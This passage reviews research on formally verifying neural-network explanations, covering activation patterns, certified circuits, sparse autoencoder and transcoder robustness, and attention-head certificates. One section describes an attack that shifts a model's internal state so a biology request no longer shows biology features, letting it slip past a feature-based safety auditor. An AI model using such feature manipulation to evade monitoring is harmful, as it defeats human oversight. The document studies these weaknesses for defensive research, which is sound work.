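Prophecy derives layer properties from data. It runs the network on many inputs, records which neurons in a layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the class from these states. Each path through the tree is a partial pattern. For example, (0, −1) and (1, −1) both have the first-layer pattern (on, off) and belong to class 1, so this pattern becomes a candidate. The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) share the pattern (on, on) but have different classes, so Prophecy discards that pattern. It ranks the candidates by support, the number of recorded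 inputs that match them, and passes the highest-ranked ones to a verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Prophecy also fixes the other neurons in the layer that have the same state for every supporting input. If this fails too, it fixes the whole layer to the states from a single input, and if that fails, it stops.

### Results on the collision-avoidance network

Gopinath and colleagues tested the method on one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, using 384,221 inputs with known labels. Learning the decision trees took about four and a half minutes and produced 25 patterns. One pattern on the fifth layer was satisfied by 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the total, and the network classified all of them as "clear of conflict".

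This is a large group for a single condition to capture, but the verifier did not prove the original pattern. The proof succeeded, within five minutes, only after two rounds of strengthening that left 48 of the layer's 50 neurons fixed. The support of 109,417 is for the original pattern, and the proved one can only be narrower. The researchers also derived input properties from the same pattern and proved all 3,600 they tried, in about a minute each. These properties came from 5,532 inputs, which suggests that most covered only one or two recorded inputs.

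Each of the network's five inputs has a physical meaning, so people can read the results. Gopinath and colleagues used linear programming to find boxes inside the convex sets, with each box giving a range for every input. In one box, the advisory is "clear of conflict" for all distances from 31,900 to 37,976 and all drone speeds from 414 to 507, with the intruder's speed and heading fixed. In another case, they looked for the smallest set of input values that guarantees a second-layer pattern. They found that at a certain distance and pair of angles, the speeds of the two aircraft did not affect this advisory. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and new to them. Some of these explanations lack a proof, however, because their boxes came from patterns that Reluplex could not prove within 12 hours.

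A pattern can also help to prove a requirement written without looking at the network. Suppose the requirement is that every input in a set A gets the output B. If every input in A follows a pattern σ, and every input that follows σ gets the output B, then the requirement holds. Proving the first condition involves only the layers up to σ, and the proof of the second can be reused for other requirements about B. Logicians call an intermediate condition like σ an interpolant.

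For one ACAS Xu requirement, the fifth-layer pattern worked well as an interpolant. The two proofs took five and two minutes, while Reluplex needed 31 minutes for the whole requirement. As a by-product, the researchers proved that 48 neurons in the fifth layer never change state anywhere in A, though a list of neuron states hardly counts as an explanation by itself.

Two other requirements were harder because the pattern covered only 5,276 of 7,618 recorded inputs for one and 256 of 441 for the other. Gopinath and colleagues split each problem into many smaller ones and ran them in parallel. The longest job took 2 hours 10 minutes for the first requirement, on which Reluplex alone had timed out after 12 hours, and 1 hour 30 minutes for the second, which had taken Reluplex alone five hours. These figures somewhat overstate the speedup, since they compare the longest of many parallel jobs with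 the total time of a single job.

### Prophecy in 2025

A later paper, *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), presents the method as a finished tool. Its rules can compare a neuron's value with any threshold, not only zero, and the tool uses Marabou, a newer verifier, for the proofs. The paper also lists uses that need no proof, such as checking a network's predictions while it runs.

On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. That rule concerns the last layer, which has one neuron for each of the ten digits, so it comes close to restating the output. For a rule about the digit 2 on the layer before, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine wrong digits after 20 minutes and timed out on the other three. The proofs also cover fewer inputs than the rules, because the tool searches only a box around the inputs that support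 the rule. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the box, if necessary to a single input, where the claim is trivially true.

One experiment in the paper applies Prophecy to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP classified 98% of a set of car and truck images correctly, and the researchers wanted rules that predict when it is right or wrong. They recorded 263,168 activation values for each of 400 correctly classified and 97 misclassified images. Fitting a decision tree to these values took 81 seconds and produced rules with three and six thresholds, which made no errors on the training images.

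The rules did poorly on new images. When the first rule predicted an error, CLIP had made one only 36% of the time, and the rule caught 8% of all errors. The rule for correct classifications was right 67% of the time. The reported percentages imply a test set with 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, so labeling every image correct would also have been right 67% of the time. With so many activation values and so few images, a tree can easily find thresholds that fit the training data by chance. Gopinath and colleagues did not try to prove these rules. The experiment shows that the mining step can run on a large model, but not that it finds rules worth proving.

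### One pattern for a whole class

Prophecy can produce many rules for the same class. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) instead looked for a single pattern across all layers for each class, to serve as its specification. They call it a neural activation pattern, or NAP.

They started from a weakness of perturbation balls. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, any two images of the same digit differ in at least one pixel by much more than 0.05, the largest radius that the 2021 verification competition used for this dataset. Larger balls soon contain counterexamples. For one image of a 1, the researchers found a misclassified variant at a distance of 0.2, while the nearest other images of a 1 were much further away. So even if a verifier certified a ball around every training image, the balls would not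 reach the test images.

To find the pattern for a class, Geng and colleagues run the network on all training images of that class and apply a threshold δ to each neuron:

- if the neuron is on for at least a share δ of the images, the pattern fixes it as on
- if it is on for at most a share 1 − δ, the pattern fixes it as off
- otherwise the pattern leaves it free

With δ = 1, only neurons on which all the images agree are fixed. A lower δ fixes more neurons, so fewer images follow the pattern. For the digit 1, the numbers were:

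| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

The researchers then used Marabou to prove that a network with four layers of 256 neurons classifies every input with the δ = 0.99 pattern as a 1. The proof covers the entire input space, not just a perturbation ball. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images, or 84%, none of which the researchers had used to find it. They describe the pattern as "a candidate machine-checkable definition of digit 1 in MNIST". They also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99. For many pairs this is obvious, because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off.

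This is the most impressive result for the view that a region can serve both purposes, but it applies to one digit, and that digit was a favourable choice. For the other nine digits, the patterns at δ = 0.99 covered between 71% and 82% of the test images. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues combined the patterns with balls of radius 0.3 around seven images and completed the proof for six of them. Near the seventh, an image of a 9, the verifier found an input that follows the pattern for 9 but for which the network's score for 4 is at least as high as its score for 9. The pattern alone therefore doesn't guarantee a classification of 9 over the whole input space.

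Colour photographs were harder still. A convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, had no pattern with δ = 1, so the researchers used lower thresholds and again added balls. With δ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.12, ten times the competition's, they obtained proofs for three of seven images. Following the competition's format, each proof rules out only one of the nine wrong labels, such as the next class on the list, and leaves open whether the network might choose one of the other eight.

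### Searching for smaller patterns

The threshold rule fixes any neuron that is consistent enough, whether or not the proof needs it. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to free the neurons the proof doesn't need. Fixing fewer neurons gives a larger region and possibly a pattern that is easier to understand. They call a pattern minimal if freeing any of its fixed neurons would break the proof.

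Their simplest method frees each neuron in turn and fixes it again if the verifier no longer succeeds. A second method frees random groups of neurons, which needs far fewer calls to the verifier. A third uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a misclassification. To exclude such an input, the pattern must keep fixed at least one of the neurons where the two differ. The method keeps all of these neurons fixed, frees the rest, and calls the verifier at the end.

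On the same four-layer digit network, the results for the digit 1 were:

| Method | Neurons fixed | Calls to the verifier | Test images of a 1 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule, δ = 0.99 | 745 | 1 | 70.1% |
| One neuron at a time | 491 | 745 | 98.6% |
| Random groups | 559 | 27 | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 630 | 18 | 85.5% |

The first line should describe the same pattern as the earlier paper, but that paper reported 84%, so the exact figures call for some caution. The improvement is still large. On a smaller network that classifies breast tumours, the one-by-one method reduced the patterns for the two classes from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32, and coverage of the test data rose from about 80% to about 95%. For both networks, the researchers kept a neuron whenever the verifier took longer than five minutes, so some of the remaining neurons may be unnecessary. Their definition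 also accepts proofs that hold only within a perturbation ball, in which case the coverage figure would overstate the guarantee.

The search helps the proof more than the explanation. A list of 491 neuron states is shorter than one of 745, but nobody can read it as a description of the digit 1. The researchers hope such patterns can eventually be translated into rules that people understand, but leave this to future work. They also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, where the neurons they selected preserved the parts of the image that a standard visualisation method highlights. No verifier could handle that network, so these patterns come without proofs. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether patterns and regions correspond to concepts at all.

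### Is the proof circular?

The pattern for the digit 1 comes from the same network that the theorem is about. The theorem establishes that the network outputs "1" for every input with the pattern, but not that any of these inputs shows a 1. A badly trained network would also have patterns that imply its outputs, and a verifier could prove those implications just as well.

In a 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their network misread as a 2, extracted its activation pattern, and computed a box inside the corresponding region. Every image in the box receives the same wrong label. This is useful for debugging, but the proof has the same form as one for a correct classification. A proof can also cover inputs that are unlike real data. In the example network, the (on, off) wedge extends to infinity, so the proof for class 1 covers inputs far from any conceivable training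 data. Similarly, a claim about all images with a certain activation pattern may include many that show nothing recognisable.

Human judgement does enter the method, through the labels. Geng and colleagues took their pattern from images that people had labelled as 1s and then checked it on test images, where it matched 959 images of a 1 and no image of another digit. This is statistical evidence that images matching the pattern show a 1. The theorem adds that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1, so no untested input can follow the pattern and still be classified as a 7. The only possible error on these inputs is to classify an image that is not a 1 as a 1. Perturbation balls depend on human judgement in a similar way, because a proof about a ball shows only that the output stays the same, and people have to decide that every image in the ball still deserves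 the same label.

The reply succeeds only if the labels remain an independent test, and Geng and colleagues sometimes weaken that independence. They show a test image labelled 7 that follows their verified pattern for 1, which is hard to reconcile with their own count of zero. They also show misclassified test images that follow the pattern of the wrong digit, and argue that the labels are wrong, not the network. They may be right about some of these images, since MNIST contains ambiguous digits. But if every conflict between pattern and label counts as a labelling error, no evidence could show that the pattern is wrong.

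Circularity is not a problem when a pattern is only an intermediate step. In the ACAS Xu proofs, the requirement specifies both the situation and the correct advisory in terms of distances, angles and speeds. The pattern comes from the network, but it appears in neither the premise nor the conclusion, so the worst a poorly chosen pattern can do is make the proof fail. This works only where someone can define the correct behaviour in terms of the inputs. That is feasible for aircraft, but images of digits lack such a definition, which was the reason to look for patterns in them.

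### Creating the regions during training

All the methods described so far look for useful regions in a finished network. *mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) creates them during training instead. The user chooses some convex regions of the input space and a linear condition that the output should satisfy on each. Training then adjusts the network so that every neuron keeps a single state throughout each chosen region, which makes the network affine there.

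The method only has to check the corners of a region. The sum entering a first-layer neuron is affine, so if it is positive at every corner, it is positive across the whole region and the neuron stays on. The layer's output is then affine on the region, and the same argument applies to the next layer. Once the whole network is affine on the region, checking the output condition at the corners is also enough. In the example network, the triangle with corners (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 0.5) lies in a single linear region. The margins at those corners are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.5 on the whole triangle.

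An earlier method, POLICE, did this for one region. With several regions, if two share the same full pattern, they lie in the same linear region of the network. Because that region is convex, the network is also affine everywhere between them, which could prevent it from learning what it should do there. Ataei and colleagues therefore give each chosen region a different pattern. They first set each neuron's state by a majority vote among the corners, or by the average of the sums at the corners. If two regions end up with the same pattern, they flip a few neurons, usually those whose sums are closest to zero. Then they compute the smallest change to the weights and biases that puts all the corners on the required sides, and they repeat these steps as training continues.

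Training imposes the output condition as a penalty with a small tolerance, so users still have to check the condition at the corners afterwards. That check is quick if there are few corners. A box with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, has 32 corners, but a box in the space of 784-pixel images has 2⁷⁸⁴. The method therefore suits problems with few inputs and known constraints, such as those in robotics and industrial control that Ataei and colleagues have in mind. On the chosen regions, the explanation is a linear formula and the proof is a short calculation, but mPOLICE provides neither elsewhere, where the network learns as usual.

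## The view that verifiers should certify circuits and replacement models

Interpretability researchers usually describe a network in terms of circuits, attention heads and the features of replacement models, rather than activation patterns, and several groups now want verifiers to certify those descriptions directly. The researcher would supply an explanation, and the verifier would try to prove that it holds for every input in a chosen set. On this view, linear regions matter only inside the verifier, which relaxes and splits ReLUs as it would for any other claim, so nobody has to interpret the regions themselves.

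### Why debugging calls for proof

Suppose a language model sometimes reveals private data, and an engineer suspects that a small group of attention heads is responsible. To confirm this, the engineer has to know whether the model can leak data while these heads are inactive, and whether the heads can be active without a leak. One example is enough to show that either can happen, but ruling it out requires a guarantee that covers every relevant input. A repair needs the same kind of guarantee, because it should remove the leak on all relevant inputs without changing the model's other behaviour on them. Even if 10,000 test prompts produce no leak, another prompt might, and people who want the data will search for one that does.

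Debugging therefore needs universal claims, but only over bounded domains. Nobody can prove that a large language model will never produce harmful text, partly because nobody can define harmful text precisely and partly because there are too many possible prompts. Similarly, software engineers cannot prove that a web browser will never crash, but they can prove that one of its routines never writes outside its own memory. Such local results also do not require each behaviour to have a single correct explanation. A circuit only has to account for the behaviour on the stated domain, and if the model can produce the same output by another route, a complete verifier will find an input that shows it.

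This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't give us reason to expect them. Engineers fix most software faults without proofs, and a low measured rate may be enough for failures that occur by chance in ordinary use. The case for proofs is stronger when someone deliberately searches for failures. Even then, a proof helps only if its domain includes the inputs that person would try and it covers that whole domain. Published work so far has trouble meeting either condition.

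### Running a circuit beside its network

A verifier normally takes one network and a condition on its outputs, but a claim about a circuit involves two computations. Hadad and colleagues therefore build a single network that contains both the original and a copy in which the components outside the circuit have fixed values. Both parts receive the same input, and the combined network outputs both sets of scores. The claim that these scores differ by at most δ is then a condition on one network's outputs, which α,β-CROWN can check.

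In the small example network, the earlier circuit keeps v₁₁ and v₂₁ and sets v₁₂ and v₂₂ to zero. Near the input (1, 0), the full network computes y₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ and the circuit computes 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so they differ by 0.2(x₁ + x₂). The difference at (1, 0) is 0.2, so the circuit passes a test at that point with a tolerance of 0.22. But in the ball of radius 0.1 around that point, the difference reaches 0.24 at the corner (1.1, 0.1), so the circuit is not faithful on the ball with that tolerance, though it is with a tolerance of 0.25.

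This bound is tight because the circuit and the network share the same inputs. On the same ball, the circuit's output lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the network's between 0.2 and 0.4. A verifier that bounded the two separately could prove only that they differ by at most 0.4.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through its components from the last layer to the first. They remove a component if the verifier can prove that what remains is still faithful, and keep it otherwise. For comparison, they run the same procedure with a quick test on sample images instead of the proof.

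They tried both versions on four networks. Three classify images: small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). Each circuit had to be faithful on three balls, each around a different image. For the classifiers, the three images came from the same class. The components were neurons in the digit network and, in the others, convolutional filters, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image.

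| Network | Components | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time, sampled | Size of certified circuit | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

(Hadad and colleagues give the digit network 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34, as do their own percentages.)

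Most sampled circuits failed on tiny changes to the images that produced them, and adding a few components was enough to prevent this. The certified circuits were robust in 100% of cases, but that result is less informative because the procedure builds them to be robust.

The number of extra components depends on the radius of the balls. The digit results in the table use a radius of 0.01. At 0.05, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified ones kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average. On TaxiNet, raising the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 left 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. A circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains very little. The procedure also keeps a component when the verifier runs out of time, so smaller robust circuits may exist at these radii, but nobody has found any.

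The results also depend on the output condition. For the classifiers, the condition used in the table compares only the score of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 (or 5 for traffic signs), so a circuit can meet it and still predict another class. Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the circuit to keep the correct class ahead of the highest-scoring other class by at least half the original margin. On the digits, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust under this condition, compared with 19% before. These sampled circuits contained 5.2 neurons on average, compared with 12.0 for the certified circuits.

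It is less clear whether the extra components improve the explanation. In one photograph of a bird, the certified circuit included a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. The perturbation was concentrated below the bird, and this filter was the only one in the layer's circuit that responded strongly there. The filter may well help the network cope with the perturbation, but it is hard to see it as part of how the network recognises birds. Hadad and colleagues present the case as an illustration, and one picture cannot show whether it is typical.

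### Patching with values the network can produce

Setting the outside components to zero is somewhat arbitrary, because some of them may never be zero on real data. Researchers often use average values instead, but the components may never all take their average values at once. Hadad and colleagues propose a stricter test, which they call patching robustness. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while the outside components take the values they would have on another input z. The verifier must prove that the output stays within the tolerance for every z in a ball around x.

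In the example network at x = (1, 0), as z ranges over the ball of radius 0.1, the neuron v₁₂ takes values between 0.8 and 1.2, and v₂₂ stays off. Since v₁₁ is 1, the circuit's output is 0.5 − 0.2v₁₂, which lies between 0.26 and 0.34. The full network's output is 0.3, so the circuit's error is at most 0.04, compared with 0.2 when patching with zeros.

Circuits found with zeros or averages often failed this test:

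| Network | Robust after zero patching | Robust after mean patching | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 176 s |

These percentages exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which happened in 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases. The CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 65 of the 72 filters under all three methods, so they simplify the network very little.

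This test is easier to pass when the ball is small. If the radius were zero, every component outside the circuit would be patched with the value it already has, so even an empty circuit would pass. For the digits, the certified circuits grew from 11.3 to 23.2 neurons as the radius grew from 0.005 to 0.05, so the size of a patching-robust circuit is hard to interpret without the radius.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

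Researchers generally prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but a circuit can be minimal in several ways. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, using a toy network built from the exclusive or, written ⊕. The exclusive or of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
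- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The network outputs the exclusive or of all six components. Equal components cancel in pairs, so the network computes x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if the exclusive or of its own components also equals x₂ for every input.

| Kind | Requirement on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | all six components |
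| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The full set of six is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it, although v₆ does nothing. (Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their example, but removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal.) In the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃, removing any one component causes an error, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together because they cancel. The circuit v₂, v₄ needs both components to compute x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. However, v₁ alone also computes x₂.

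The example also shows that a proof may settle little about mechanism. In the circuit v₁, the output is a copy of x₂, while in the circuit v₂, v₄, it is computed by combining x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. Both circuits are provably faithful on every input and neither contains an unnecessary part, but they describe different mechanisms. Either circuit is enough for predicting the output, but someone who wants to repair the network has to know about both, because changing v₁ leaves the other route in place.

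Stronger kinds of minimality generally need more calls to the verifier. For a network with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of calls proportional to log n. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take on the order of n² calls, because each removal may make another one possible, so the procedure has to recheck the remaining components.

The search is much easier when faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the toy network, where v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. When monotonicity holds, a subset-minimal circuit can be found in a single pass that tests each component and removes it if the remaining ones are still faithful. Suppose the pass ended with a circuit C that contained a smaller faithful circuit. Pick a component of C that the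 smaller circuit lacks. When the pass tested that component, the other components still present included the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity they were faithful, so the pass would have removed the component, which contradicts its being in C.

Hadad and colleagues proved that faithfulness is monotonic under three conditions. First, the circuit has to pass the input test and the patching test at the same time. Second, the set of inputs used for patching has to contain the set used for the input test. Third, if some components can take certain values on one input, and other components can take certain values on another, a single input in the set must produce all of those values.

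Researchers can ensure that the first two conditions hold, but there is no reason to expect ordinary networks to meet the last one. In the example network, the ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0) contains an input with v₁₁ = 1.2 and another with v₁₂ = 1.2, but no input in the ball has both, because x₁ would have to be 1.2. Without the last condition, the proof of faithfulness still holds, but subset-minimality is no longer guaranteed.

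Monotonicity also lets us look for the smallest faithful circuit. A group of components is a blocking set if removing it from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets, any faithful circuit contains a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two components. The smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons on 50 digit images, which gave a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit for each image. Some circuits from the simple one-pass procedure matched this bound.

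### Certifying the discovery method instead

All these circuits depend on the images used to find them. Hadad and colleagues obtained 100 digit circuits from 100 groups of three images. None of them is the only circuit for the digit 7, because another three images could lead to a different one.

*Certified Circuits* addresses this kind of dependence with a guarantee that holds under limited edits to the dataset. The method runs an existing discovery algorithm many times on random subsets of the examples for a concept. It keeps the components whose role is stable and leaves the unstable ones undecided. In tests on two kinds of image classifier and on GPT-2, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than the baselines and had up to 80% fewer components. They also performed better on images unlike those used to find them.

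The method works with any discovery algorithm and needs no verifier, so it can handle much larger networks, but it doesn't guarantee anything about how the circuit behaves on a given input. Stability under changes to the data is a useful check on the researcher's method, but the engineer debugging the leaking model needs a claim about the model. In principle, one could combine the two guarantees by running Hadad and colleagues' procedure on many random subsets of the data, though a single run can take 50 minutes even on a small image classifier.

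### Replacement models under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff asked whether the features of replacement models (sparse autoencoders and transcoders) stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. In each of 1,000 sentences, they picked the word with the most dictionary senses. They produced paraphrases by replacing one word before it with a synonym, replacing all the content words before it, or having a language model rephrase the sentence.

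For each sentence, they recorded the model's internal state at the chosen word under every paraphrase and drew the smallest box that contained these states. An attack then searched the box for the point whose 20 strongest features overlapped least with those of the original sentence. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. A value of 0.5 means that the lists share about 13 of their 20 features. The averages over all layers were:

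| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rephrasing | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, overlap fell to 0.27 when one word was replaced with a synonym, and to 0.05, or about two shared features, after a full rephrasing.

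These figures describe points in a box that may not correspond to any real sentence. Ladner and Althoff illustrate the danger with a request to "culture a sample" using equipment bought online. On the original sentence, four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder concerned biology. After the attack, none did, so a safety auditor who relied on these features could let the request through. The attack chose its point from the whole box around the paraphrases, so the example does not show that swapping one synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone", would hide the biological features, although Ladner and Althoff present it that way.

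The features may also change because GPT-2's own response changes. It predicted a different next word for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful replacement model should have different features when that happens. A change in features is therefore a fault in the replacement only if the replacement no longer matches the model, which has to be measured separately.

### Bounding the gap between model and replacement

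Ladner and Althoff measure the match with a construction like that of Hadad and colleagues. The verifier runs a layer and its transcoder side by side, or compares a sparse autoencoder's output with its input, and tries to prove that no coordinate differs by more than δ anywhere in the box. Trying different values of δ gives the smallest upper bound the verifier can prove, and an attack gives a lower bound on the true worst-case difference.

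The size of replacement models is an obstacle. In GPT-2, the internal state at each word has 768 coordinates, and the autoencoder has 24,576 features. But the autoencoder has only one nonlinear layer, between two affine maps. Once the verifier has replaced each nonlinear unit with a straight line plus an error interval, it can multiply everything out into a single small matrix without storing a set with 24,576 dimensions. A typical check of one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

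For the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, the verifier could usually prove a δ below 1. Ladner and Althoff saw changes of about that size in the model's own state when they perturbed its input. The gap was larger in later layers and generally larger for transcoders than for autoencoders. The values found by attacks rose along with the proved bounds, so a loose verifier does not fully explain the growing gap. Ladner and Althoff think the replacement models for later layers are too inaccurate to support meaningful interpretations.

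Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the whole set of possible errors, instead of training it only on individual states. This lowered the proved bound by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features per input from 74 to 14.

The improved bound was still far from tight. In one set of runs with this training, it was about 50 for the median sentence and above 870 for a quarter of the sentences, although the median box radius was only 0.69. With a fixed radius of 0.01, the training made the median bound worse, raising it from 11 to 30, probably because the model gave up some accuracy on the original sentences for robustness that such a small box does not need.

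The verifier can also identify features that are certain to stay among the top 20. It computes the range of each feature's strength over the box, and a feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Even after retraining, this test guaranteed only two or three of the original top 20 features. The test is cautious because it assumes all the other features can reach their maximums at the same time, so more features may stay in practice.

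Bounds for other models were looser. Llama 3.2's autoencoder keeps only its 32 strongest features, and the verifier must determine which features these could be. With a full rephrasing, it could not determine whether 131,037 of the 131,072 features at layer 1 would be kept. It still proved a median bound of about 1.9, roughly ten times the error that attacks found.

### The plan to verify a model block by block

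These proofs begin in the middle of the model, with a box drawn around states that the researchers recorded. A paraphrase they did not record could produce a state outside the box, where the bound does not apply. To cover every combination of synonyms, the verifier would have to start from a set of inputs and follow it through all the earlier layers. The accumulated approximations would often make the set too large to be useful by the time it reached the layer of interest.

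Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a language model one block at a time, where each block has an attention layer followed by a small feedforward network. Each block gets its own input box. The first box contains all the allowed versions of the sentence, and the later ones contain the recorded states. For each block, the verifier computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible output and checks that this set fits inside the next block's box. If every output set fits, no allowed version of the sentence can produce a state outside the boxes, so the bounds on the replacement models hold for all of them.

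At present the sets don't fit. For the layer-6 autoencoder in GPT-2, the box is about five times too small. Enlarging it would make the bound much looser, because the bounds grow much faster than the boxes. When Ladner and Althoff increased a fixed radius fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, the median bound for autoencoders retrained at each radius rose from 95 to about 18,000. They suggest giving the verifier more time, or retraining blocks of the language model itself to shrink their output sets, which would also help every later block. Nobody has yet completed the chain for an entire model.

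### Certifying what an attention head looks at

Zhang and colleagues certify attention heads directly, so they do not need a replacement model. For each word it processes, a head distributes weights over the words in the text. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues ask three questions about a ball around the numbers that represent the words:

- Do the same one or more words keep the highest weights throughout the ball?
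- Do certain chosen words always receive at least a given share of the weight?
- How much can the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly the head spreads its attention, vary?

A verifier can prove more by using the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose it has shown that the weights on three words lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two words to tie at 0.5. But the three lowest values already add up to 1, so they are the only possible weights, and the first word's weight is always 0.2 higher than the second's.

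Heads 0.10 and 0.1, the two supposed detectors of a repeated name, are both in GPT-2's first attention layer. Inspecting single inputs reveals part of the gap between their certified rates, 100% and 1.7%, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as invisible to that method. Without any perturbation, head 0.1 behaved as expected on only 36 of the 60 sentences, compared with all 60 for head 0.10. Head 0.1's certified rate also implies that on at least 35 of those 36, the verifier could not rule out a change within the ball, though some of these cases may be stable.

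The same results can be combined into a certificate for several heads. The published pair passed jointly on only one of 60 sentences, and head 0.1 was the limiting factor. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 passed jointly on all 60, even at twice the radius. This suggests that certificates could help choose between candidate circuits that look equally good on the original sentences.

The balls are very small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, the smallest change that replaces one piece of text with another. The comparison between heads 0.1 and 0.10 used a radius of 0.0005. These balls therefore contain the original sentence and numerical variations of it that don't correspond to any text, but no other sentence, which limits what the result can contribute to safety. On BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, Zhang and colleagues also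 used sets that contain five paraphrases of a sentence. Two heads that had looked the same in the small balls differed on these sets, but the test covered only three groups of sentences.

### Sampled estimates in place of proofs

The comparison of heads 0.1 and 0.10 concerns only the first layer, where Zhang and colleagues derive the bound for the most-attended word mathematically. For deeper layers, they approximate everything before the layer by a linear function that matches the model at the original input. The true function can differ from this approximation at other inputs, so they add an error term. They calculate this term by measuring how much the model's slope changes at 30 sampled points in the ball, taking the largest value, and enlarging it by a safety factor.

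This is weaker than a proof, because they may not have sampled the worst point. For GPT-2's next-word predictions, they use 20 samples to estimate how the perturbation affects most of the vocabulary. With a safety factor of 1.5, an attack changed the prediction in two cases that the method had certified. They raised the factor to 2, and attacks then found no counterexample among 450 combinations of sentence and radius on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny. This is useful evidence, but a stronger attack could require an even larger factor.

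Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call all their certificates sound. They point out that a valid bound on the error exists and that it was always larger than their estimate. But the existence of that bound does not validate a certificate computed with the estimate. On their four-layer test model, the valid bound was at least 75 times the estimate, and few certificates would probably still hold if they were computed with it.

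The multi-layer results are best read as careful stress tests. At GPT-2's second attention layer, the method certified that the most-attended word would not change in 47.9% of cases, while attacks failed to change it in 78.1%. For the whole model's next-word predictions, it certified 49 of 50 sentences at a radius of 0.0005 and 20 of 50 at 0.002.

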